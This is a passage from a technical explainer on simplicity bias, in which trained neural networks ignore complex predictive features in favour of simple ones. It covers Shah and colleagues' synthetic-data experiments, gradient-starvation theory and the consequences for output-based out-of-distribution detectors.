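# Neural networks that ignore complex predictive features, and the consequences for detecting distribution shift

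## What does it mean for a network to ignore a feature?

A neural network that classifies images or other data can often reach the right answer in more than one way. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest way before, or instead of, more complicated ones. In the extreme form, the network's output depends only on the simplest useful property of the input. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this form in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using data in which they had planted one simple clue and many complex ones.

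The finding matters for a common safety check, which monitors a classifier's output and raises an alarm when the inputs no longer resemble the training data. Shah and colleagues remarked that such checks may fail because they can't detect a change in a property that has no effect on the output.

### From a picture to a probability

A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels reaches the network as 30,000 numbers, three per pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations, and they serve as input to the next layer. (The nonlinear step is essential. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows with a few lines of algebra, a stack of layers without it collapses into a single layer.) The last layer produces one number for each class, the logit, and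 the softmax function turns the logits a₁, a₂, … into probabilities:

p_j = exp(a_j) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + …)

If a network with two classes, swan and bear, gives a picture a swan logit of 3 and a bear logit of 1, the probability of swan is exp(3)/(exp(3) + exp(1)), or about 0.88, and that of bear is 0.12. The network therefore predicts "swan" with a confidence of 0.88. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities. Raising the swan logit from 3 to 5 increases the confidence to 0.98. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes much of the high confidence of classifiers' wrong answers to the fast growth of the exponential. The probabilities of swan and bear also add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, even if it shows a teapot.

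A model score is any number computed from the network's output, such as a logit, a softmax probability, or the energy, which combines all the logits into one number.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them, usually to lower the cross-entropy loss. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For the picture above, it is 0.13 if the picture shows a swan and 2.13 if it shows a bear. Cho (2025) explains in *Machine Learning* that counting mistakes does not work as a loss because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the count, so the count can't be used to tell which way to move them. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this on a small random batch of examples at a time.

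*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the truth, where the truth is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a network gives a picture of a swan a 0.88 probability of being a swan, the slope for the swan logit is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12, so training raises that logit slightly. If it gives a picture of a bear the same probability of being a swan, the slope is 0.88, so training lowers the logit by more. The slope is large when the network is wrong and shrinks as its prediction improves, regardless of which property of the picture the prediction is based on.

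Training on random batches offers some protection against misleading patterns. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives the example of several photographs of huskies in snow, which could get training stuck on the pattern "snow means dog". A batch without those photographs lets the weights move away from that pattern. This works only if the pattern is confined to a few pictures, because one that runs through the whole training set is present in every batch.

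### Features, simple and complex

A feature is a property of the input that may help predict the label, such as an animal's colour, its outline or the snow behind it. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses a common formal definition, in which a feature is a function that takes the whole input and returns a single number indicating whether some attribute is present. A feature is predictive if it predicts the label better than chance on the training distribution. With two classes, Paren measures how predictive a feature is by the share of examples on which the sign of that number matches the label.

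Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between simple and complex features with pictures of white swans and bears. Colour alone classifies most of the pictures correctly, since a white animal is usually a swan and a dark one a bear, but it fails on polar bears. Shape classifies nearly all of the pictures correctly, including those of polar bears. However, a rule that distinguishes a swan's outline from a bear's using raw pixels is far more complicated than one that tests for whiteness. So colour is the simple feature in this example, and shape is the complex one, even though it predicts better.

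They define how simple a feature is in terms of the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with one predicted label from inputs with the other. A feature's complexity is the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that gets the best accuracy the feature allows. Suppose one number measures whiteness, with every swan above 0.1 and every bear below −0.1. One cut separates them. Now suppose that along another number the classes alternate in five bands: bear, swan, bear, swan, bear. Separating these takes four cuts, so the second feature is more complex, although both predict the label perfectly.

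Paren finds no consensus on how to define simplicity, and points out that pieces are hard to count outside toy data. Other definitions use the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature, how easily a linear classifier can read it out of an untrained network, or the length of the shortest program that computes it. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases because they all track how much information it takes to describe the function. That is plausible, but calling shape more complex than colour in photographs is still a judgement, not something we can count like the four cuts needed to separate five bands in a dataset.

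In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use a broader concept, availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use a feature, whatever the reason. For example, an object that fills more of the picture is more available, even if the decision boundary it requires is no simpler. They also distinguish core features, which define a class as people intend it, from shortcut or spurious features, which only accompany the class in the training data. Their example of a shortcut is texture. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified mainly by texture, whereas people use shape. Such a network might fail on a hairless cat, because its wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's.

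A simple feature is not necessarily spurious. Colour, for example, may well be the core feature for telling ripe tomatoes from green ones, in which case a preference for this simple feature does not reduce accuracy.

### What counts as ignoring

An output is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature leaves the output the same. Shah and colleagues test for this by shuffling. For the swans and bears, assuming the images could be edited well enough, the test would give each animal the colour of another one picked at random, so that colour no longer carries information about the label. The network's accuracy on the edited images is its randomised accuracy for colour. If this falls to 50%, which is chance, the network's success depended on colour. The test then restores the original colours and shuffles the shapes. If the accuracy and the distribution of logits both stay the same, the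 network is invariant to shape.

The condition on the logits matters because a network could keep every prediction right after the shuffle while becoming less confident, and such a network would not be ignoring shape. Many networks give a feature little weight but not zero, so Hermann and colleagues measure reliance on a continuous scale. The difference between little weight and none matters for detecting distribution shift, because even a weak response gives a detector some signal.

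Networks ignore features for different reasons. This report focuses on redundancy. If colour already predicts the label on the training set, the loss is low, and learning shape can reduce it only a little further, even though shape also predicts the label. A network can ignore a feature that it is able to learn. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from their synthetic data, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

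Other features go unused because they never vary in training. Every image in the training set of an X-ray classifier is an X-ray, so "this is an X-ray" cannot help to tell one disease from another. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) call such properties domain features and argue that training on labels discards them. A model might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignore his color. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which provides no gradient to preserve a property shared by all the classes. Their 2025 proof that domain features are discarded completely assumes ideal compression, which they acknowledge may not occur in practice, so a real network may retain some information about them. Even so, a constant feature poses the same problem for a detector as a redundant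 one. If someone gave the classifier a holiday photo, the output might not show that the image wasn't an X-ray.

Other features, such as whether the animal faces left or right, vary freely in training and have nothing to do with the label. A good classifier should ignore these, which is a problem only for a user who wants to be alerted to them.

### Distribution shift and how to score a detector

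Distribution shift is a difference between training and use in the distribution of inputs or labels. In the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. In a label-preserving shift, which they call covariate shift, P(X) changes but the set of classes stays the same. For example, a network trained on photographs of swans and bears might be given drawings of them, or one trained only on brown bears might be given polar bears. In a new-class shift, or semantic shift, the inputs belong to none of the classes the network was built for. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an aeroplane. The system should give no answer in this case, because neither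 label is correct.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data; inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). Most of the research aims to detect new classes and expects the classifier to handle changes that preserve the label. One setting in the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) tests both, requiring a detector to flag unfamiliar classes while accepting familiar ones under altered conditions. Medicine can be an exception, as the 2021 survey notes, because a hospital may want the system to reject anything that departs from the training data. Whether failing to flag a changed feature is a fault therefore depends on the use. Accepting a polar bear labeled "swan" is a failure, but a detector that accepts a sketch of a swan may be working as intended.

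A detector usually consists of a score and a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 detector uses the highest softmax probability as its score and treats inputs with low values as suspect. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that simple scores of this kind still tended to match the best available.

A common measure of detector quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a random OOD input a higher anomaly score than a random ID input. Suppose three ID inputs have anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs have scores of 0.3 and 0.5. The OOD input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has 0.5.

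AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the scores themselves are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. A user who saw only one of those confidences would have been badly misled. But the AUROC for separating noise from digits was 0.90, because confidence on real digits was mostly even higher.

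FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and a detector whose score is unrelated to the shift accepts 95% of OOD inputs. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang et al.) reports an FPR@95 of 53% for classifiers trained on medical images and tested on handwritten digits, so more than half of the digits passed as medical images.

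If a network's output does not depend on a feature, changing only that feature leaves the output the same. Any detector that uses only the output, such as one based on logits, confidence or energy, therefore gives the same result before and after the change, even if the change is obvious to a person looking at the picture.

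## What experiments showed complete invariance to complex features?

Complete invariance is hard to demonstrate with ordinary photographs, because nobody can list all the features in a photograph or change one without changing others. In 2020, Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by making their own datasets. They set how complex each feature was and how well it predicted the label, then checked which features the trained networks responded to.

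### The datasets

In most of the datasets, each example is a list of 50 numbers, called coordinates, with a label of −1 or 1. Each coordinate is one feature.

In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a k-slab coordinate, the classes alternate in k bands between −1 and 1. Separating them takes four cuts for a 5-slab and six for the more complex 7-slab. The narrowest gap between opposite classes is 0.2 in both linear and slab coordinates, so a wider gap can't explain why a network would use the linear coordinate and ignore a slab.

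A noisy linear coordinate is the same as a linear one for 90% of the examples. For the other 10%, its value falls anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the label. A classifier that uses only this coordinate can do no better than chance on those examples, so its accuracy can't exceed 95%.

The dataset LMS-5 ("linear and multiple 5-slabs") has one linear coordinate and 49 5-slabs. MS-(5,7) has one 5-slab and 49 7-slabs, which makes the 5-slab the simplest feature. Noisy LMS-7 has one noisy linear coordinate and 49 7-slabs. Any single slab coordinate is enough to classify every example correctly. Shah and colleagues also randomly rotated the data, which makes each of the 50 input numbers a mixture of all the features.

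The MNIST-CIFAR dataset uses real images. Each image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST and a tiny colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a 0 with an automobile, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A network could tell the classes apart by the digit, which is the simple feature, or by the vehicle, which is the complex one.

### The shuffling test

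The test works as in the swans and bears example. The researchers first shuffle the simple feature across examples and measure how well the network does. In MNIST-CIFAR, a picture of an automobile might now be paired with either digit.

Next they restore the original examples and replace all the complex features at once. If the replacements come from an example of the opposite class, an LMS-5 example's simple feature indicates one class while its 49 complex features indicate the other.

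A drop in accuracy after shuffling the simple feature shows that the network relies on that feature, but not that it ignores the complex ones. Suppose a network predicts the positive class when its score, 3s + c, is positive. Here s is 1 if the simple feature indicates the positive class and −1 if it indicates the negative class, and c does the same for a complex feature. On the original data s and c always agree, so every score is 4 or −4. The prediction always follows s, so shuffling the simple feature reduces accuracy to 50%, while shuffling the complex feature leaves every prediction correct. A network with the score 4s, which is invariant to the complex feature, would have the same accuracies.

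The two networks can be distinguished by their scores, because shuffling c lowers the scores of half the positive examples from 4 to 2 in the first network but changes no scores in the second.

Shah and colleagues also report AUC, which measures how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones. They use the area under the precision-recall curve, not AUROC. Recall is the share of positive examples that score above a threshold, and precision is the share of examples above the threshold that are positive. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. With two equally common classes, a perfect ranking has an area of 1 and a random one about 0.5. In the example above, shuffling the simple feature leaves the first network with an AUC of about 0.8, because c still moves positive examples up the ranking, while the invariant network's AUC falls to 0.5.

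An AUC of 0.5 after the first shuffle is therefore much stronger evidence than an accuracy of 50%. Shah and colleagues conclude that a network is invariant if shuffling the complex features also leaves the accuracy, the AUC and the logit distribution unchanged.

### Results when every feature predicts well

The networks passed this test for invariance in every case. (One figure caption in the paper swaps the two shuffles, but its text and tables give the results as below.)

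| Dataset | Simplest feature | Complex features | Networks | AUC, simplest feature shuffled | AUC, all complex features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | linear | 49 5-slabs | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | 5-slab | 49 7-slabs | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | photograph | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

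Shuffling 49 features so that they contradicted the simple one in half of the examples did not move the scores of the two classes closer together. The logits of a fully connected network had essentially the same distribution before and after the shuffle, and so did those of the network tested on MNIST-CIFAR.

The networks ignored 5-slabs in LMS-5 but relied on a 5-slab in MS-(5,7), where every other feature was more complex. So a network's response to a feature depends on which other features are available, and even a nonlinear feature can cause a network to ignore more complex ones.

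A shortage of data can't explain the invariance, because the networks that learned the complex features after the simplest one was removed needed no extra training examples. On MNIST-CIFAR, GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it could use only the photographs of automobiles and trucks. Even with 249 complex features and one simple one, a fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units used only the simple feature.

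Shah and colleagues then tried three optimisers (SGD, Adam and RMSProp) with four activation functions, and the AUC with the simplest feature shuffled stayed between 0.495 and 0.502. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had no effect, and neither did penalties on large weights or starting weights ten times larger or smaller than usual. The result also held in two dimensions, with one linear coordinate and one 7-slab. Ensembles and adversarial training, two common ways to make classifiers more robust, didn't remove the invariance.

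They also tried two other pairings for MNIST-CIFAR, one with the digits 1 and 4 and one with airplanes and ships. Shuffling the photographs again left the AUC at 1.00. Shuffling the digits lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.54 across the four networks and three pairings. The highest of these values might reflect a very faint response to the photographs, which would matter to a detector even if it never changed a prediction. They could also be noise, since the same architecture could score 0.50 on one pairing and 0.53 on another.

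Another experiment supported the same conclusion without shuffling. Shah and colleagues looked for universal adversarial perturbations, small fixed changes that ruin a network's accuracy when added to every input. For the MNIST-CIFAR images, 99.3% of the perturbation was in the digit, although altering the photograph might also have reduced accuracy if it had any influence on the output. In LMS-5 and MS-(5,7), 99.6% and 99.9% of the perturbation was in the simplest coordinate.

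All these networks started from random weights. Shah and colleagues also tested a network that had already learned to use a complex feature before the simple one was available. They trained it to 100% accuracy on 7-slabs alone, then replaced a slab it wasn't using with a linear coordinate and continued training. The network kept using the complex feature but began to rely on the linear coordinate as well. The researchers suggest this happened because the loss was still slightly above zero, so using the linear coordinate could reduce it further. They also tried starting from a blend of the trained weights and random ones. When at least half of the blend was random, the network ended up relying on the linear coordinate alone.

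### Results when the simplest feature is less accurate

In these datasets, a network that ignores the complex features loses no accuracy on ordinary test data. In noisy LMS-7, ignoring them reduces accuracy, because the noisy linear coordinate allows at most 95%, while each of the 49 slabs allows 100%.

Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks, with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units. For each network, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. A network that had learned a slab could have exceeded 95%, so this procedure would have selected it. The six selected networks had test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%. Their accuracy stayed at 94% to 95% when all the slabs were shuffled, but fell to 50% when the noisy linear coordinate was shuffled. Without the noisy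 coordinate, the same architectures reached about 100% accuracy with the same 40,000 examples.

Accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above what the noisy coordinate alone allows. The networks must have memorised many of the ambiguous training examples, which lowers the training loss without helping on new data. This failure is surprising because learning a single slab would have been enough to classify all of those examples correctly.

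The evidence for invariance is weaker here than for LMS-5 because the paper reports only accuracies for this experiment, and small changes in the logits can leave accuracy unchanged. A network may use the slab values to identify and memorise individual examples, in which case its logits would still depend on them a little. The result still establishes that the networks failed to use the slabs as predictors. Shah and colleagues add that their search doesn't prove SGD could never find a better solution.

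### Later experiments

*Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) calls MNIST-CIFAR the standard test for simplicity bias, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to look for networks that do respond to the CIFAR photographs.

The 2020 experiments did not include a vision transformer, a type of image network that has since become common. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small one on MNIST-CIFAR and measured an accuracy of 99.85%. Accuracy fell to 48.05%, close to chance, when they shuffled the digits, but stayed at 99.85% when they shuffled the photographs. They had expected this, as they wanted a case where their own method, which pushes networks towards simpler functions, would not help. The method left the pattern unchanged.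 Zhang and colleagues report only accuracies, which confirm that the network relies on the digit but don't rule out a faint response to the photograph. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also finds a stronger simplicity bias in vision transformers than in ResNets, so there is no sign that the newer architecture avoids the problem.

The result for noisy features depends much more on the setting. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 photographs, with one colour for each of the ten classes, and varied how often the colour matched the class. They then tested the networks on photographs without borders. Accuracy was 78.2% when the colour had matched the class in 50% of training photographs, 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95% and 10.2%, about chance, at 100%. So a border that matched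 the class 95% of the time weakened the networks' learning of the photographs but didn't prevent it, unlike the simple feature in noisy LMS-7.

One possible reason is the kind of noise. When the border is wrong, a network that relies on it makes a confident mistake, which cross-entropy penalizes heavily. The ambiguous examples in noisy LMS-7 lie close to the decision boundary, where mistakes add less to the loss. The paper is a preprint, and its theory contradicts itself on whether shortcut solutions have larger or smaller weights than the alternatives, but the measurements don't depend on the theory.

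The amount of training data also affects which features a network uses. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer, but less reliably than its shape. A shuffling test much like the 2020 one showed that networks trained on few examples relied mainly on colour, while those trained on many relied mainly on shape. The change was gradual, and networks near the crossover used both.

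They explain this in terms of data compression. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, but if it predicts better, it saves some bits on every example. The complex rule becomes worthwhile once the number of examples multiplied by the saving per example exceeds the number of extra bits needed to describe it. The dataset sizes at which this formula predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with those at which the networks switched. If two features predict the label equally well, the saving is zero and no amount of data makes the complex one worthwhile, which fits the results for LMS-5. For noisy LMS-7, by this formula, the outcome might change with more than 40,000 examples. Shah and colleagues didn't report trying this.

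Paren tested fully connected networks and transformers on features made of bits, in which the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the positions is odd or even. Longer features are harder to learn. Five easy features each predicted the label 60% of the time, and a sixth predicted it perfectly. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures learned to use the sixth feature when it was 8 bits long. At 10 bits or more they failed, unless the easy features were as short as 2 bits. Yet both could learn a 16-bit feature from 8,000 examples if it was the only one. As in noisy LMS-7, the networks fitted almost all of the training data by memorising it. With an endless supply of fresh examples instead of a fixed training set, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often got worse. These experiments used Adam and a related optimiser instead of SGD.

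The closest result in natural images is from *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained networks on images in which fine texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples, textiles and types of ground. An image can be split into low-frequency components, which capture gradual changes such as shading, and high-frequency components, which capture fine detail. The networks got most of their accuracy from a few low-frequency components. Removing some of these from both the training and the test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, so the finer detail was the better predictor. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%. A simple feature can therefore keep a network from making full use of a better one outside of toy data. But the networks still made some use of the other frequencies, so they were not completely invariant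 to them.

### What planted features leave open

Shah and colleagues describe the wider relevance of their results as a conjecture, but several reviewers still thought the paper claimed too much. One argued that researchers can always construct a dataset on which an algorithm biased towards simplicity will fail, so Shah and colleagues needed to show that their datasets were realistic. This is a fair objection to the claim that simplicity bias explains the failures of networks in general, but it has less force against the narrower finding that networks with ample capacity showed no response at all to 249 useful features. That result was far from obvious in advance.

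Another reviewer suspected that the cross-entropy loss caused the invariance, because earlier research had found that a modified loss led networks to learn more than the simplest solution. But cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation, because Shah and colleagues also proved a version of their result for a small network with a different loss.

The same reviewers question whether MNIST is simpler than CIFAR-10, which the paper treats as intuitive and doesn't measure. The comparison also mixes complexity with predictive power, because the digits allow nearly perfect accuracy while the photographs alone gave 95.4%. The synthetic datasets don't have this problem because every noise-free feature in them predicts the label perfectly.

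In most real data, no simple feature is perfectly predictive. The later experiments suggest that in such cases networks often make some use of the complex features.

The planted features are also independent given the label. Among the positive examples in LMS-5, for instance, knowing the linear coordinate doesn't help predict which band a slab value falls in. Real features are more entangled. A swan's colour and outline occupy the same pixels, and lighting affects how both appear, so a network that responds to one may pick up traces of the other. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit and the vehicle are in separate halves of the image, so a network can ignore one half entirely. Marty and colleagues note the same limitation in their framework, which assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features. They expect that a network given several partly predictive features may blend them, so that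 no single one dominates.

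## Why does gradient descent stop at the simplest feature?

The networks in these experiments had enough capacity and data to learn the complex features, so the cause must lie in the training process. The usual explanation is that the simple feature produces a larger gradient than the complex ones at the start of training, so the network learns it first. Once the network fits the training data with that feature, the loss is close to zero, and the gradient for the other features fades. Researchers have proved versions of this for networks with one hidden layer.

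### A theorem for a small network

Shah and colleagues proved their version for a simplified dataset, LSN ("linear, 3-slab and noise"). The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example is a list of d numbers:

- The linear coordinate equals y.
- The slab coordinate is 0 if y = −1. If y = 1, it is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The other d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise and have nothing to do with the label.

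The linear coordinate needs one cut and the slab needs two, but each predicts the label perfectly.

The network has k hidden units. Each unit adds up the coordinates, multiplied by its weights, and applies the ReLU function, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is "on" for an example if its sum is positive. The output is

f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + v_k ReLU(w_k·x)

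and its sign gives the predicted class. Each output weight v is fixed at 1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the weights w. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). The quantity y f(x) is the example's margin, so the loss falls as the margin rises and is zero from a margin of 1 onwards.

Theorem 1 assumes very small starting weights, with variance 1/(dk log⁴ d), and a number of training examples at least proportional to d². The number of hidden units can be as large as about d²/log d. Each training step uses a large, fresh batch. After a fixed number of steps, with high probability, the test error is close to zero and the weights of every hidden unit have these sizes, where c is a constant:

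- linear coordinate: about (2/√k)(1 − c/√log d)
- slab coordinate: at most of order 1/(√(dk) log d)
- all noise coordinates together: at most of order 1/(√k log d)

The linear weight is therefore larger than the slab weight by a factor of roughly √d.

### The first training step

Suppose d is 50, as in the experiments, with 100 hidden units and a step size of 0.4. The output weights are then 0.1 or −0.1, and a typical starting weight is about 0.0009.

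An example pushes on the input weights of every unit it activates as long as its margin is below 1. The push on each weight is the product of y, the corresponding input coordinate, and the unit's output weight. A training step averages these pushes over the batch.

For the linear coordinate, y times the value is always 1, so every example pushes the weight in the same direction. With random starting weights, a unit is on for about half of the examples, which gives an average of 1/2. The linear weight changes by 0.4 × 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.02, more than 20 times its typical starting size.

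For the slab coordinate, the negative examples contribute nothing because their value is 0. The positive examples have values of 1 and −1 equally often, and their contributions nearly cancel because the slab's own weight only slightly affects whether the unit is on. The 48 noise terms together are typically √48, or about 7, times as large as the slab term, so the unit is on for about 56% of the positive examples whose slab value has the same sign as the slab weight, and for about 44% of the others. Each group makes up a quarter of the data, so the average contribution is (0.56 − 0.44)/4, or about 0.03, and the push on the linear weight is about 17 times larger. In general, the slab average is about 0.2/√d.

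The cancellation occurs because the slab coordinate averages to zero in both classes. It predicts the label only through its distance from zero, and a single unit with tiny random weights barely responds to that distance. The same is true of any slab whose bands are symmetric around zero.

The second step makes the cancellation almost complete. In a unit with a positive output weight, the linear coordinate now adds about 0.02 to the sum for a positive example, while the noise typically adds or subtracts 0.006. The unit is on for nearly all positive examples, whatever their slab value, so the pushes of 1 and −1 cancel. A unit with a negative output weight is on almost only for negative examples, whose slab value is 0. The average push on the slab weight falls roughly a hundredfold, while the average push on the linear weight stays at 1/2. The slab loses most of its gradient while the loss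 is still high because the linear coordinate now determines which units are on.

### How training ends

The linear weights grow by 0.02 per step and reach 0.2, which is 2/√k, after ten steps. A positive example then turns on the 50 units with positive output weights, and each adds 0.1 × 0.2 to the output. In general, the output is

(k/2) × (1/√k) × (2/√k) = 1

At this point the hinge loss is zero, so there is no gradient and learning stops. Strictly, the theorem describes the network just before this, when the margins are slightly below 1, and the proof doesn't cover the last few updates.

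Shah and colleagues note that the slab weights don't change much from their starting values, and nothing drives them to zero. In the example with 50 coordinates, the first step can more than double a slab weight, but only to about 0.002, or 1% of the final linear weight. Changing the slab value from 1 to −1 would then typically move the output by about 0.003, less than the noise coordinates do. So the theorem allows a very small response to the slab, which would be hard to see in a plot of the logits.

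These numbers are only an illustration, because the proof needs a far larger d. With a step size of 1 or less, d must have more than 5,000 digits. The evidence for realistic sizes comes from the experiments.

LSN also favors the linear coordinate in a way that LMS-5 didn't. The two classes in LSN are 2 apart along the linear coordinate but only 1 apart along the slab coordinate, whereas the two gaps in LMS-5 were equal. Shah and colleagues state that their result holds even if the linear gap is much smaller than the slab gap, but their theorem covers only LSN.

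### Gradient starvation

Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which never reaches zero. With two classes, an example's margin is the logit of the correct class minus the other logit. The example's influence on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class, which equals

1/(1 + e^margin)

At a margin of 5, this is 0.0067, or about 0.7% of full weight. If colour alone gives a picture of a swan a margin of 5, the picture contributes almost nothing to learning about shape. A training set of 50,000 such pictures has about as much influence as 335 badly misclassified ones.

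Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They studied common and rare features rather than simple and complex ones. In their model, every example of a class contains one feature, some also contain a second, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Suppose 10% of the examples contain the second feature, and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the first. They proved that the network is then at most 72% confident about an input with only the second.

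If both features are equally common, their bound rises to 99.99% and no longer implies any starvation. For starvation to occur, one feature needs a head start, which comes from frequency in their model and from the cancellation of the slab's gradient in LSN.

Longer training helps little because the margin in their model grows no faster than the logarithm of training time. Reaching a margin of 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching a margin of 5.

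They also brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of photographs. A network trained on these reached 100% accuracy on altered test photographs but only 43.2% on the originals. This shows that the network relied heavily on brightness, but not that it ignored everything else, because misleading brightness could easily have outweighed a weak response to the animals' shapes.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea for features of different strengths. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both directions. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal direction, even though its boundary passed very close to some of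 the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the Adam optimiser did not make the network learn the curved boundary again.

Their theorem treats the network as infinitely wide, so that its weights hardly move and its output is almost a linear function of them. A "feature" in this theorem is a direction in the space of the network's gradients, not a property of the input, and its strength measures how easily the network can respond to it. The researchers consider two features whose training is slightly coupled, and use cross-entropy with weight decay. They prove that making the stronger feature even stronger lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one:

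dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

Here z₂ is the final response to the weaker feature and s₁ is the strength of the stronger one. The response falls, but the theorem doesn't establish that it reaches zero, which complete invariance would require.

### What the network converges to

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) showed in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that, for a broad class of datasets and under idealised conditions, a network does not pick up the complex features however long it trains. This holds even though the cross-entropy gradient never quite vanishes.

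They begin with a definition of simplicity bias that doesn't require a list of features. Under this definition, a biased network depends only on a low-dimensional projection of the input, which means a few fixed combinations of the input numbers. As in the shuffling test, its output must stay about the same when everything outside the projection comes from a different example. A new network trained on only the ignored part must also reach high accuracy. Otherwise, the first network might be ignoring useless information.

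Their theorem assumes that the coordinates are independent given the label and that a single cut can separate the classes along exactly one of them. At least one other coordinate must also predict the label perfectly, but with a more complicated boundary. The network is infinitely wide and starts in the "rich" regime, where the weights move far enough to adapt to the data. It trains with cross-entropy by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If training converges, and some technical conditions hold, the final output is proportional to

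ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx₁)

where x₁ is the linear coordinate and γ is its smallest distance from zero. No other coordinate appears in the formula, so the network is completely invariant to all of them, however many there are.

The proof builds on a 2020 result by Chizat and Bach, which shows that such a network converges to a maximum-margin classifier. Morwani and colleagues define the margin as the output for the least certain example when the total size of the weights is fixed. The linear coordinate raises that output the most for a given amount of weight, so putting weight on a slab instead would lower it. This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' claim that networks ignore complex features at the expense of the margin. Shah and colleagues define the margin as the distance between the examples and the decision boundary, which would be larger if the network used every feature.

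The theorem also requires γ to be at least 1, while the gap between the classes along any other coordinate is at most 1. The linear gap is therefore at least twice as wide as the others. LSN just meets this condition, but LMS-5 does not, so the theorem does not cover the invariance observed in the LMS-5 experiments.

Morwani and colleagues also report that networks trained on photographs depended on a low-dimensional projection. They used Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet) and a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds. The projection need not match a feature that a person would name, such as colour.

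### Data that one cut cannot separate

A network on MS-(5,7) also ignored the complex features, even though its simplest feature was a 5-slab that no single cut can separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, extended the theory to data of this general kind. (Their "two-layer" networks have one hidden layer. The name counts the layers of weights.)

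The networks start with very small weights, so the output is close to zero and every example has the same influence on the gradient. In this phase the hidden units don't affect one another. Each unit turns towards the direction in which its activation agrees best with the labels, or disagrees most if its output weight is negative. The stronger the agreement or disagreement, the faster the unit's weights grow. Agreement, G, is half the average of the label y times the activation, for a unit whose weight vector has length 1.

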